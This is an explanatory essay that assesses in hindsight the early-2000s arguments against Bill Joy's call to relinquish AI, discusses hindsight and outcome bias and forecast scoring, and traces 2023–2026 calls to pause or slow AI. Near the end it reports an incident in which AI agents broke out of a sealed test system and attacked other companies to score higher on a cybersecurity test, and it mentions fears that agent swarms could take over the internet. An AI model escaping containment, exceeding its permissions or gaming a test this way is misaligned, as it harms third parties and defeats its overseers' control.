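# Whether the early 2000s case against halting AI looks sound in hindsight

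## What Bill Joy proposed in 2000 and what his critics answered

In his 2000 *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, proposed that humanity give up developing some of the most powerful technologies then in prospect, including intelligent machines. He feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines and materials atom by atom) could drive humanity extinct. Over the next decade, most writers who took powerful artificial intelligence seriously rejected his proposal. Most of them accepted that the danger was real but argued that it was unworkable to give up the technologies because competitors would continue, no authority could enforce a ban, and a frightened public would do more harm than good.

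These early critics were the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosophers Max More and Nick Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the law professor John McGinnis. They wrote between 2000 and 2010, and much of their case rests on guesses about what powerful AI would cost and who could build it. A reader in 2026 can compare those guesses with what happened.

### Joy's proposal

Joy traced his unease to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Until then he had thought of sentient robots as science fiction. He had also expected Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to run out around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics then persuaded him that the law could hold for another 30 years. If it did, by 2030 people would be building machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000,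 which he thought would be enough for human-level intelligence.

Joy considered the new technologies worse than nuclear weapons, partly because an engineered microbe or a robot could copy itself, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Building a bomb also takes rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy expected the new technologies to need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so a small group with the right knowledge could cause a catastrophe. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, with cures and better crops among the rewards, whereas governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories.

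Joy first considered other ways to avoid the danger. He thought settling space would leave most people behind, and the settlers might take the danger with them. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had suggested an immune system for the biosphere to catch runaway nanomachines, but Joy thought it could itself damage the biosphere. He saw relinquishment as the remaining option, and defined it as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He never listed what should be given up. His critics mostly read him as asking for the end of whole fields, though in places he wrote only of "certain" technologies within them.

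Joy took hope from the renunciation of biological weapons. The United States had unilaterally abandoned its program, reasoning that such weapons are hard to create but easy for others to copy, and international conventions had since banned biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993). He also drew a warning from nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have handed atomic weapons work to an international agency, but the United Nations never adopted it, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. Joy thought such a race was very hard to end once it had begun. But he saw no war or implacable enemy driving the work in 2000, so he believed there was still time.

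Joy admitted that checking compliance would be difficult, because it gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work, and the distinction is hard to draw with commercial technologies. He wanted inspections modeled on those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Firms would need new protections for their intellectual property before they could tolerate such openness. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath, and would have to be ready to blow the whistle at great personal sacrifice.

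The critics went on to exploit a tension in this position. A technology that needs no large plant or rare material is frightening because almost anyone might build it, but it also leaves inspectors with very little to inspect.

### Relinquishment, moratorium, slowdown

People in this debate often misunderstand each other because they have different proposals in mind. Relinquishment means deciding not to develop a technology at all. A moratorium, or pause, halts some kind of development for a set time or until developers meet a condition. A slowdown reduces the pace of development without stopping it. Restraint is the general term for all three.

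An argument that defeats one of these proposals may not apply to another. For instance, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, among the objections to slowing down, the question of whether humanity is supposed to never build powerful AI and die when the sun swallows the Earth. That is a fair question for someone who wants relinquishment, but it is irrelevant to a delay of ten years.

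Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, added the option of differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Under this policy, vaccine research would run ahead of research on biological weapons, and defenses against hostile nanomachines would be in place before many states could build such machines. The policy includes deliberate delay, so Bostrom did not oppose all restraint, but he put superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) among the technologies to speed up. He thought humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could then help with the other dangers.

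### Why a halt seemed to need everyone

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted that the dangers Joy described were real, and he had helped bring them to Joy's attention. He objected to Joy's proposal largely on economic grounds, writing that in a competitive environment, relinquishing technological advance would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He added that a field like nanotechnology had no center that anyone could shut down, because many separate projects to make things smaller were converging on it. He also pointed to the patients who would go without treatment if research stopped.

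The argument that giving up a technology is economic suicide is strongest when one country or company does it alone. If all rivals stopped together, none would lose ground to another, though all would forgo the gains.

Max More put the chances of global relinquishment at "practically zero" in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which came out about a month after Joy's essay. He was replying for Extropy Institute, an organization that promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits. He argued that six billion people, many of them in desperate need of the medical and material benefits, would not agree to go without, and that the military uses made agreement even less likely. The world had already failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. AI was part of the debate from the start, as More's press release *Extropy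 Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000) listed it among the technologies that Joy would have people renounce.

Joy repeatedly wrote that "we" must relinquish these technologies. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001), who worked at a small nonprofit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, answered that no such "we" existed. He argued that a humanity able to decide together against AI could much more easily decide to end world hunger. He allowed that opposition might work against cloning or genetically modified food, because opponents succeed if those technologies merely stay rare. But he called AI and nanotechnology "catalytic" and argued that relinquishing a catalytic technology would require making sure that nobody ever developed it, even once.

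Seven years later, in a chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) developed this into a classification of strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs one group with enough talent and money. A majoritarian strategy works if most parties go along, even if some do not. A unanimous strategy fails if a single party defects. He wrote that speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, and slowing a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy. Halting a technology tends to require a unanimous strategy, which he called impossible, since sooner or later someone will defect.

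The classification is more useful than the verdict Yudkowsky drew from it, because it exposes the assumption behind that verdict. A majoritarian strategy is enough so long as no single defector can cause a global catastrophe. Yudkowsky treated whether one defector could do so as a property of AI itself, which people could not change. But the number of parties able to defect depends on what the technology costs and who controls the inputs. If only a few states and companies have the resources to build dangerous AI, a halt requires unanimity only among them. Yudkowsky has since changed his mind about whether a halt is feasible, and in *Can a technology really be stopped?* he and Nate Soares argue that governments could halt AI by controlling chips.

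Bostrom worried about holdouts too. National laws against a destructive form of nanotechnology would bring little safety if less scrupulous countries went ahead, and strategic bargaining might make it infeasible to bribe them all into a treaty. For the extreme case, a nanotechnology that could destroy the biosphere, he proposed that a coalition press the holdouts to accept temporary limits and monitoring, and use force if persuasion failed. He thought restraint was possible in principle but might require great sacrifices, which some dangers would justify.

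### Why a ban looked unenforceable

Even if governments signed a ban, they would still have to stop people who ignored it. Kurzweil expected a ban on broad fields to drive the work underground, beyond the reach of ethics or regulation, and leave terrorists and other irresponsible people as the only ones with the expertise.

Yudkowsky argued that Moore's law would continue even if the United States and most other nations outlawed AI, and that the more computing power people have, the less insight they need to build an AI. At some point a non-compliant nation could build one, later a non-compliant faction, and later still a lone hacker in a basement. Eventually AI might emerge by accident.

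McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, contrasted AI with nuclear weapons. Building a bomb requires substantial infrastructure and relatively few technologies, whereas AI could be developed by many routes, and institutions no richer than colleges were already researching it. He wrote that the work could be done "in a garage". He thought international institutions could not verify even a ban on nuclear weapons, so a treaty on AI had no chance of success. He also doubted that Joy's oath would work. Many scientists would refuse to take it because they did not share Joy's forecast, and governments would not let their own scientists keep it because computing is important to national defense. Industry would also pay scientists well to break it. Even those who took the oath sincerely, he argued, could hardly tell in advance which discoveries would advance AI.

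Bostrom made the point more carefully than the others. He wrote that preventing the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible. A watertight ban would be exceedingly difficult in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, at least for "technologies that do not rely on rare materials or large manufacturing plants". He added that some bans need not be watertight. Leaky regulation may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanomachines could be terminal.

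Bostrom seems to have had nanotechnology in mind. Earlier in the same paper he remarked that, unlike nuclear weapons, it needs no rare radioactive isotopes or large, easily identifiable factories. He did not say whether AI resembles nanotechnology or nuclear weapons in this respect. Yudkowsky and McGinnis treated AI as cheap and dispersed, which was reasonable at the time but uncertain. If the most capable AI turned out to depend on scarce chips from a few enormous plants, Bostrom's sentence would no longer apply to it, and McGinnis's contrast between AI and nuclear weapons would be much weaker. McGinnis partly acknowledged this by limiting his claims to "current technology and current geopolitics".

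Yudkowsky asked whether someone might stop the chips instead. He pictured a planetwide shift away from computing as such, and said he would first like to see the world give up nuclear weapons as a test case. He did not discuss controlling a narrow class of chips while leaving the rest of computing alone.

### Why a failed ban looked worse than none

The critics also argued that relinquishment would be harmful, not just futile. In the Extropy Institute essay, More argued that partial relinquishment would raise the odds of disaster, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". McGinnis similarly argued that if the United States gave up AI, rogue nations would have a stronger incentive to develop it.

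Yudkowsky had a subtler version of the argument. More computing power makes it easier to build some kind of AI, but he thought it does not make it easier to work out how to give an AI benevolent goals, which is a problem of understanding. If a ban slowed AI research while chips kept improving, whoever finally broke the ban would need less skill than the pioneers would have needed without one, and would be less likely to have solved the safety problem. Delaying AI without delaying hardware would therefore make the eventual outcome worse.

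That argument depends on the assumption that a ban would not affect hardware progress. It also neglects what people could learn in the time gained, though Yudkowsky expected a ban to cripple the spread of safety research as well. He said explicitly that relinquishment makes sense only if a few years' delay is worth having a non-compliant state or faction develop AI first. How bad that trade looks depends on how far behind the careless parties are, which the critics did not estimate.

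### What the critics wanted instead

Kurzweil favored what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers would give up particular dangerous designs but not the whole field. One example was a guideline against building physical devices that can replicate in the natural environment, from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group that Drexler had founded. Another was a scheme under which nanomachines would need codes from a secure central server to copy themselves. On this view, he and Joy differed only over "granularity", meaning how much of a technology to give up. Both examples concern nanotechnology, and he offered none for AI.

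Kurzweil added in a letter to *Wired* that fine-grained relinquishment would buy time to develop defenses. The letter survives in *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a post to a mailing list of technology enthusiasts. The novelist Vernor Vinge liked the fine-grained approach but warned against any relinquishment whose enforcers would have to keep the forbidden technology for themselves. In his Extropy Institute essay, More accepted voluntary limits like Kurzweil's but expected reckless developers to ignore them. He concluded that open societies had to move faster to have defenses ready.

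Yudkowsky recommended that people pick the technology they like and accelerate it. His choice was "Friendly AI", meaning AI that reliably benefits humans. He valued this approach because, unlike a ban, it can start to bring benefits before its supporters have any political power. McGinnis wanted the American government to fund such work through peer-reviewed grants, modeled on those for medical research, starting with a modest program.

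### Three fears that go by the name of backlash

Joy's early critics argued, among other things, that alarm about AI would backfire. The word "backlash" now covers several different worries of this kind, and the early critics did not hold all of them.

Yudkowsky expected public panic to produce bad laws. He kept hearing proposals to build "unbreakable" rules into AI, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He thought such rules were unworkable, and he predicted that Congress would choose similar ones if it regulated AI. He thought a technophobic panic would make this more likely, and he saw a good chance that public misinformation would peak at the worst possible time. McGinnis and More were less specific. McGinnis feared that exaggerated alarm would stifle useful inventions. More complained that Joy was scaring a public already unreasonably afraid of genetic engineering, and that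 this could only "put a drag on progress".

Among the early critics, only Yudkowsky clearly voiced a different worry, that hostility toward AI would discredit the people trying to make it safe. If the public came to see AI as evil, he wrote, Friendly AI would be "tarred with the same brush", and researchers would find it harder to spread their ideas in universities and companies. He could imagine a movement that knew enough to attack careless projects harder than careful ones, but he considered the hope of one close to fantasy.

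No critic writing between 2000 and 2010 predicted that companies or their allies would organize to defeat people who urge restraint. Writers voiced that fear only later. Joy came closest when he foresaw strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom of action that verification would bring, but he meant that people would object to inspections, not that anyone would campaign against the advocates of restraint.

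The first reaction to Joy showed little sign of panic or hostility. *Wired* printed about ten pages of letters from 85 readers in its July 2000 issue. *Responses to Joy in Wired* describes most of them as favorable, which disappointed its writer, who had expected them to savage Joy. Letters that a magazine's editors pick from its own readers are weak evidence of what the wider public thought.

### The testable claims

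The table quotes the critics' predictions, some of which are firmer than others. More and Yudkowsky wrote of near or complete impossibility, while Bostrom wrote "probably" and limited his claim to the world as it was then.

| Claim | Author | Year | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can stop the race | More, for Extropy Institute | 2000 | "I view the chances of success for global relinquishment as practically zero" |
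| Nobody can stop the race | Kurzweil | 2000 | "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations" |
| Nobody can stop the race | Yudkowsky | 2001 | "a degree of social unity that humanity simply does not possess" |
| Nobody can stop the race | Bostrom | 2002 | "probably impossible to prevent it from being developed" |
| Nobody can stop the race | Yudkowsky | 2008 | "an impossible unanimous strategy" |
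| Nobody can stop the race | McGinnis | 2010 | "impossible to regulate research into AI without empowering the worst nations on earth" |
| Nobody can enforce a ban | Kurzweil | 2000 | "will only push these technologies underground" |
| Nobody can enforce a ban | Yudkowsky | 2001 | "noncompliant nations, then of noncompliant factions, then of a lone hacker" |
| Nobody can enforce a ban | Bostrom | 2002 | "exceedingly difficult to make a ban 100% watertight" |
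| Nobody can enforce a ban | McGinnis | 2010 | "Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage" |
| Public alarm would do harm | More, for Extropy Institute | 2000 | "scaring a public already unreasonably afraid of some advanced technologies" |
| Public alarm would do harm (bad laws) | Yudkowsky | 2001 | "the final set of regulations adopted to be completely unworkable" |
| Public alarm would do harm (safety research) | Yudkowsky | 2001 | "tarred with the same brush" |
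| Public alarm would do harm | McGinnis | 2010 | "such fears will smother beneficial innovations" |

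## How to judge an old forecast fairly when the outcome is known

A reader in 2026 knows that governments have not halted AI, which the early critics could not have known in 2000 or 2010. That knowledge can distort judgment through two biases that psychologists have measured. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

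### Hindsight bias

The psychologist Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), gave Israeli students a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that reported one of four possible outcomes as true, a different one for each group, so three of these groups read something false. All the students then estimated the chances of each outcome. Those who had read no outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%.

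Fischhoff ran six such comparisons across four events, with 24 reported outcomes in all. Students rated every outcome as more likely when they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported outcome also changed which facts they thought mattered. In the account, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

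Readers of Bostrom's 2002 paper can make the same mistake. If they know how much AI now depends on advanced chips, they will be tempted to treat a qualifying clause about rare materials and large manufacturing plants as central to his argument.

Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff told another 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they had not heard it, and the gap was still 9.2 points. When he asked 94 students to guess how others who did not know the outcome had answered, the gap was 8.7 points. Asking what More or Kurzweil could have foreseen is much the same task.

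Later attempts to repeat the experiment in which students tried to ignore the outcome have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) found the bias among 890 participants, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and the pooled effect across all its comparisons was only 0.12 standard deviations. A catalog of replications, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists another failed replication from 2024, but its subject and wording are so close to those of the Brazilian study that the two may report the same data.

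Across many studies, hindsight bias is real but modest on average. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (2004) and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham had earlier combined 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* (1991) and reported a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. Yudkowsky, who retold the Gurkha experiment in his essay *Hindsight bias*, wrote that people "vastly" overestimate how predictable an outcome was, which is a stronger claim than these averages support.

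### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated that decision at 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and at −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

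The students may have thought the physician knew more than the description mentioned, so Baron and Hershey repeated the test with simple gambles and told participants that a fair roulette wheel decided the result. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

This finding has held up well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death, a larger gap than in the original study. Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked said outcomes should not count, but only 44 people in the replication said so, and even they rated the successful decision higher.

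Both biases currently favor the critics of halting AI. No halt has happened, so their prediction looks more obvious than it was and their reasoning looks better. If governments agreed to a halt in 2027, More's argument from 2000 would be as good as it is today, but many readers would think less of it.

### Four questions for an early claim

In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reported that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them to reconstruct the earlier point of view might. Four questions help with that reconstruction:

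1. What exactly did the author say, and under what condition?
2. Did the condition come about?
3. Was the reasoning good on the evidence of the time?
4. Could the forecast have affected the outcome?

The exact words matter because people misremember forecasts, even their own. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events on the trips were. Weeks or months later, the same people overestimated the chances they had given to events they believed had happened.

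The exact wording also matters because "it will not happen" and "it cannot happen" are different claims. More wrote about the chances of global relinquishment, so he was saying that it would not happen. Yudkowsky called a unanimous strategy impossible, which is a claim about what people are able to do. A quarter of a century without a halt fits both claims, but it also fits the view that governments could have halted AI and never seriously tried. To test whether a halt is impossible, one has to look at serious attempts or at whether the means of enforcement exist. A single successful halt would refute the claim that it cannot happen. Neither More nor Yudkowsky set a date, so the record up to 2026 is only an interim result.

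A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. McGinnis and Kurzweil both argued, in effect, that if the law-abiding world banned AI, rogue states or terrorists would take the lead. No such ban exists, so there is no result to compare with the prediction. It would be wrong to count the claim as correct because nothing has contradicted it, since nothing has contradicted the opposite claim, that a ban would make rogue states fall behind. Kurzweil's warning that relinquishment would be economic suicide can't be scored either, because no country has tried it.

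One can still look for indirect evidence, such as what happened when governments restricted something similar. But a world with such a ban would differ from ours in other ways too. Governments that could agree on a ban would probably also cooperate better in catching violators, so evidence about what rogue states could do today may exaggerate what they could do under a ban.

Judging the reasoning means asking what an informed person could have known when the author wrote, and other writing from the time helps answer that. In 2000 Joy, who disagreed with the critics about almost everything else, also expected the dangerous technologies to need no large facilities, which suggests the assumption was natural. Two years later Bostrom limited his own claim to technologies that need neither large facilities nor rare materials. So a careful writer could already see that the conclusion depended on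 the assumption, even if nobody knew whether it would hold for AI.

Some forecasts affect the outcome they predict. A rumor that a bank will fail, for example, can cause the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money. If enough influential people believe that nobody can halt AI, few will try, and the absence of a halt will then seem to prove them right. A forecast can also make itself wrong, as when a warning of disaster leads people to prevent it. In either case, the forecaster should not get full credit or blame for the result. Whether the early dismissals had any such influence depends on who read them and what those readers did.

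### How little a correct forecast can prove

Even if a forecast was clear, unconditional and had no influence on events, we may learn little about the forecaster from a single correct prediction. Fischhoff gave the example of nuclear war in the 1960s. The fact that none occurred disproves only an estimate of 100%, so nobody can prove someone wrong who claims the chance was zero, 7% or 98.6%.

More's "practically zero" can serve as an example. Read it as a 1% chance of a global halt by the end of 2026, and imagine a second forecaster in 2000 who put the chance at 20%. No halt has happened. A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better:

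- More: (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001
- The imagined forecaster: (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04

More's Brier score is 400 times better, but that score measures how close each forecast came to the result. To judge which forecaster had the better picture of the world, we can compare how strongly each expected what happened. More gave the absence of a halt a probability of 0.99 and the other forecaster gave it 0.80, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24. Someone who had thought the two equally credible in 2000 should now put the odds at 1.24 to 1 in More's favor, raising their confidence in More from 50% to about 55%. Reading "practically zero" as one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred barely changes the likelihood ratio.

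A halt would have been far more informative. The imagined forecaster had given it twenty times the probability that More did, so the same reader's confidence in More would have dropped from 50% to about 5%. People who make extreme forecasts risk losing a great deal of credibility if they are wrong, for little gain if they are right.

The record counts heavily against anyone who was sure of a halt. It favors More by almost 10 to 1 over a forecaster who gave a halt a 90% chance. But Joy was never that confident. He hoped for relinquishment and thought there was still time, which is compatible with thinking success fairly unlikely.

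A long series of similar cases would show which of the two forecasters was more accurate. If the world had faced fourteen independent decisions about halting a technology, and More had put the chance of a halt at 1% and his rival at 20% each time, fourteen refusals to halt would favor More by about 20 to 1. The history of AI does not supply such a series, because failed calls for a halt in different years are not independent. Many of the same companies and governments turned them down for many of the same reasons.

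### Dertouzos's objection

In his column *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), for MIT Technology Review, the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos rejected Joy's proposal because he thought people cannot foresee what their inventions will do. The engineers who built time-shared computers in 1963 wanted to spread the cost of a $2 million processor among many users, and the Pentagon's research agency built the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet, to avoid buying expensive machines for its contractors. Both succeeded instead because they let people share information. Dertouzos also doubted that hindsight could settle even the basic questions about a technology. He argued that nobody can say whether cars or nuclear power have been good for society on balance, yet Joy wanted to make such judgments in advance.

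Kurzweil also opposed relinquishment, but in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange the magazine printed later, he called this argument "irrelevant". He wrote that one does not need to foresee every use of biotechnology to see the danger if every college laboratory can make self-replicating pathogens. Dertouzos replied that nobody had any basis for saying whether machine intelligence would be achieved.

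Dertouzos has a point about overall verdicts. Deciding whether the world was right to go on developing AI would require adding up benefits and harms of very different kinds and comparing the total with the total for a world in which people had stopped. The objection has much less force against claims about feasibility, because one can look up whether governments agreed to a halt and how many companies can make the most advanced chips. The early critics' claims about harm fall in between. One can check whether legislators passed a particular law after a public scare, but calling the law harmful requires a judgment about what would have happened without it.

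Dertouzos also differed from the early critics of Joy on whether a halt was possible. He wanted people to wait until there was more than imagination behind the danger, and to stay "ready to stop, when danger is imminent". That advice makes sense only if stopping remains possible later, which More and Yudkowsky denied. If a halt turns out to be impossible, that outcome will show that the critics were right about feasibility, but also that Dertouzos's plan to wait was unsafe.

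### The opposite error

A reader who takes these biases seriously may end up excusing every forecaster. Almost any failed forecast can seem reasonable for its time if the reader assumes the forecaster could have known very little, and then nobody learns from the failure.

Baron and Hershey accepted that outcomes can be useful evidence. When an evaluator does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a fair reason to suspect a bad decision, and they gave space-shuttle accidents as an example. Results also teach people about the world. In another of their experiments, 111 students imagined a partner who drew cards for both of them, with red cards winning money. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. A black card from the unknown deck is a good reason to expect fewer red cards in it and to switch decks. Many of the students also thought less of the partner for drawing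 a black card, without good reason, since the partner could not have known it would be black.

The same standard applies to the early critics' failures. If AI has turned out to need enormous facilities, that is strong evidence against the assumption that it would be cheap and dispersed, and any conclusion based on that assumption should be re-examined. Whether the critics were careless to assume it is a separate question that depends partly on how confident they were. Bostrom called a halt "probably impossible" and named an exception, so he allowed for the possibility that he was wrong. Someone who called a halt impossible without qualification can't later use the uncertainty of the future as an excuse.

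## The case that the critics were right: every call for a halt has failed so far

By December 2026, more than 26 years after Joy's essay, no government had halted AI development and no leading company had given it up. The simplest verdict is that the early critics were right. AI turned out to be hugely valuable, many organizations can build it, and any that stops loses ground to the rest. The people who could stop therefore have strong reasons to ignore calls for a halt.

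### The argument as its defenders make it

In 2000 Kurzweil and More could only promise that AI would be valuable, but investors now put a price on it. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If people will buy shares despite that warning, a warning alone is unlikely to make them give up the product.

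The number of developers matters because each can carry on if another stops. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes "a world with a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". These are mostly well-funded companies rather than the lone hacker in a basement whom Yudkowsky imagined. But the argument still applies, because even between two rivals who distrust each other, the one that stops risks falling behind.

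American officials describe that harm in terms of a race. In the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, three senior officials wrote that the AI race "is America's to win". NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that President Trump told journalists "whoever wins AI, wins", and that House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us". Both men were making Kurzweil's argument about economic suicide and extending it to national power.

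Developers have reasoned similarly. The legal publication Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying that it builds something it considers dangerous because, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei described humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable".

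In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. The benefits and the prospect of safety are reasons not to want a halt. Only the point about authoritarian states bears on whether a halt is feasible, and only if those states would refuse to take part.

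The wider argument has the same gap. AI's value, the number of developers and the disadvantage of falling behind help explain why no developer would stop alone, but not why they couldn't all stop together under a rule that applied to everyone. The argument also needs the premise that nobody is both able and willing to impose such a rule. The main evidence for that premise is what happened to the calls for restraint made since 2023.

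### Two calls for a halt

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published the best-known call in March 2023. The signers asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The signers included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's most prominent researchers, as well as Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The call eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures.

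No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Within about a year, OpenAI's competitors had released models that matched or surpassed GPT-4. Musk illustrates the critics' point well, because he signed the letter calling for a pause and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter appeared.

Kurzweil declined to sign. He thought the threshold was too vague to be practical and warned that those who agreed to pause might fall far behind companies or nations that did not. He had raised this objection to relinquishment in 2000 and was now applying it to a six-month halt.

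In October 2025 the same institute organized a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would have no set end date and would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably. Bengio and Wozniak signed again, joined by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The chief executives of the leading AI companies did not sign, and no government has adopted the prohibition.

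### From halting to slowing

The calls of 2026 came from people inside the industry, who asked for less. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had broken out of a sealed test system and attacked at least two other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

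A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies. By early August the total had reached 1,324, and Willison (2026) listed OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. They wanted the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI endorsed the effort, writing that "at some point in the future" AI might be advancing so fast that the world would need to pace it. The blogger thezvi reproduced the company's text in *Frontier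 Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to slow how fast it improves its models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those in the OpenAI incident could take over the entire internet.

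Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other companies did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he said he was not asking companies to halt training.

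Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed him the same day. Trump dismissed the idea the next day, saying that the warnings were exaggerated and that unnamed "negative forces" were behind them. *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* (Chitwood, 2026) reports that he thought the only safeguard AI needed was "a strong and smart president". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

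Sacks was right that any one company could slow down alone, but antitrust law forbids competitors from conspiring to limit what they offer customers. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety discussions, and Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI. They claimed that the public exchange of September 12 amounted to an illegal deal, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

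The plaintiffs want better chatbots sooner, but they are also concerned about safety. Their lead attorney said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) noted that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. So the suit threatens a slowdown that companies arrange among themselves, but not one ordered by the government, which Trump had refused five days earlier.

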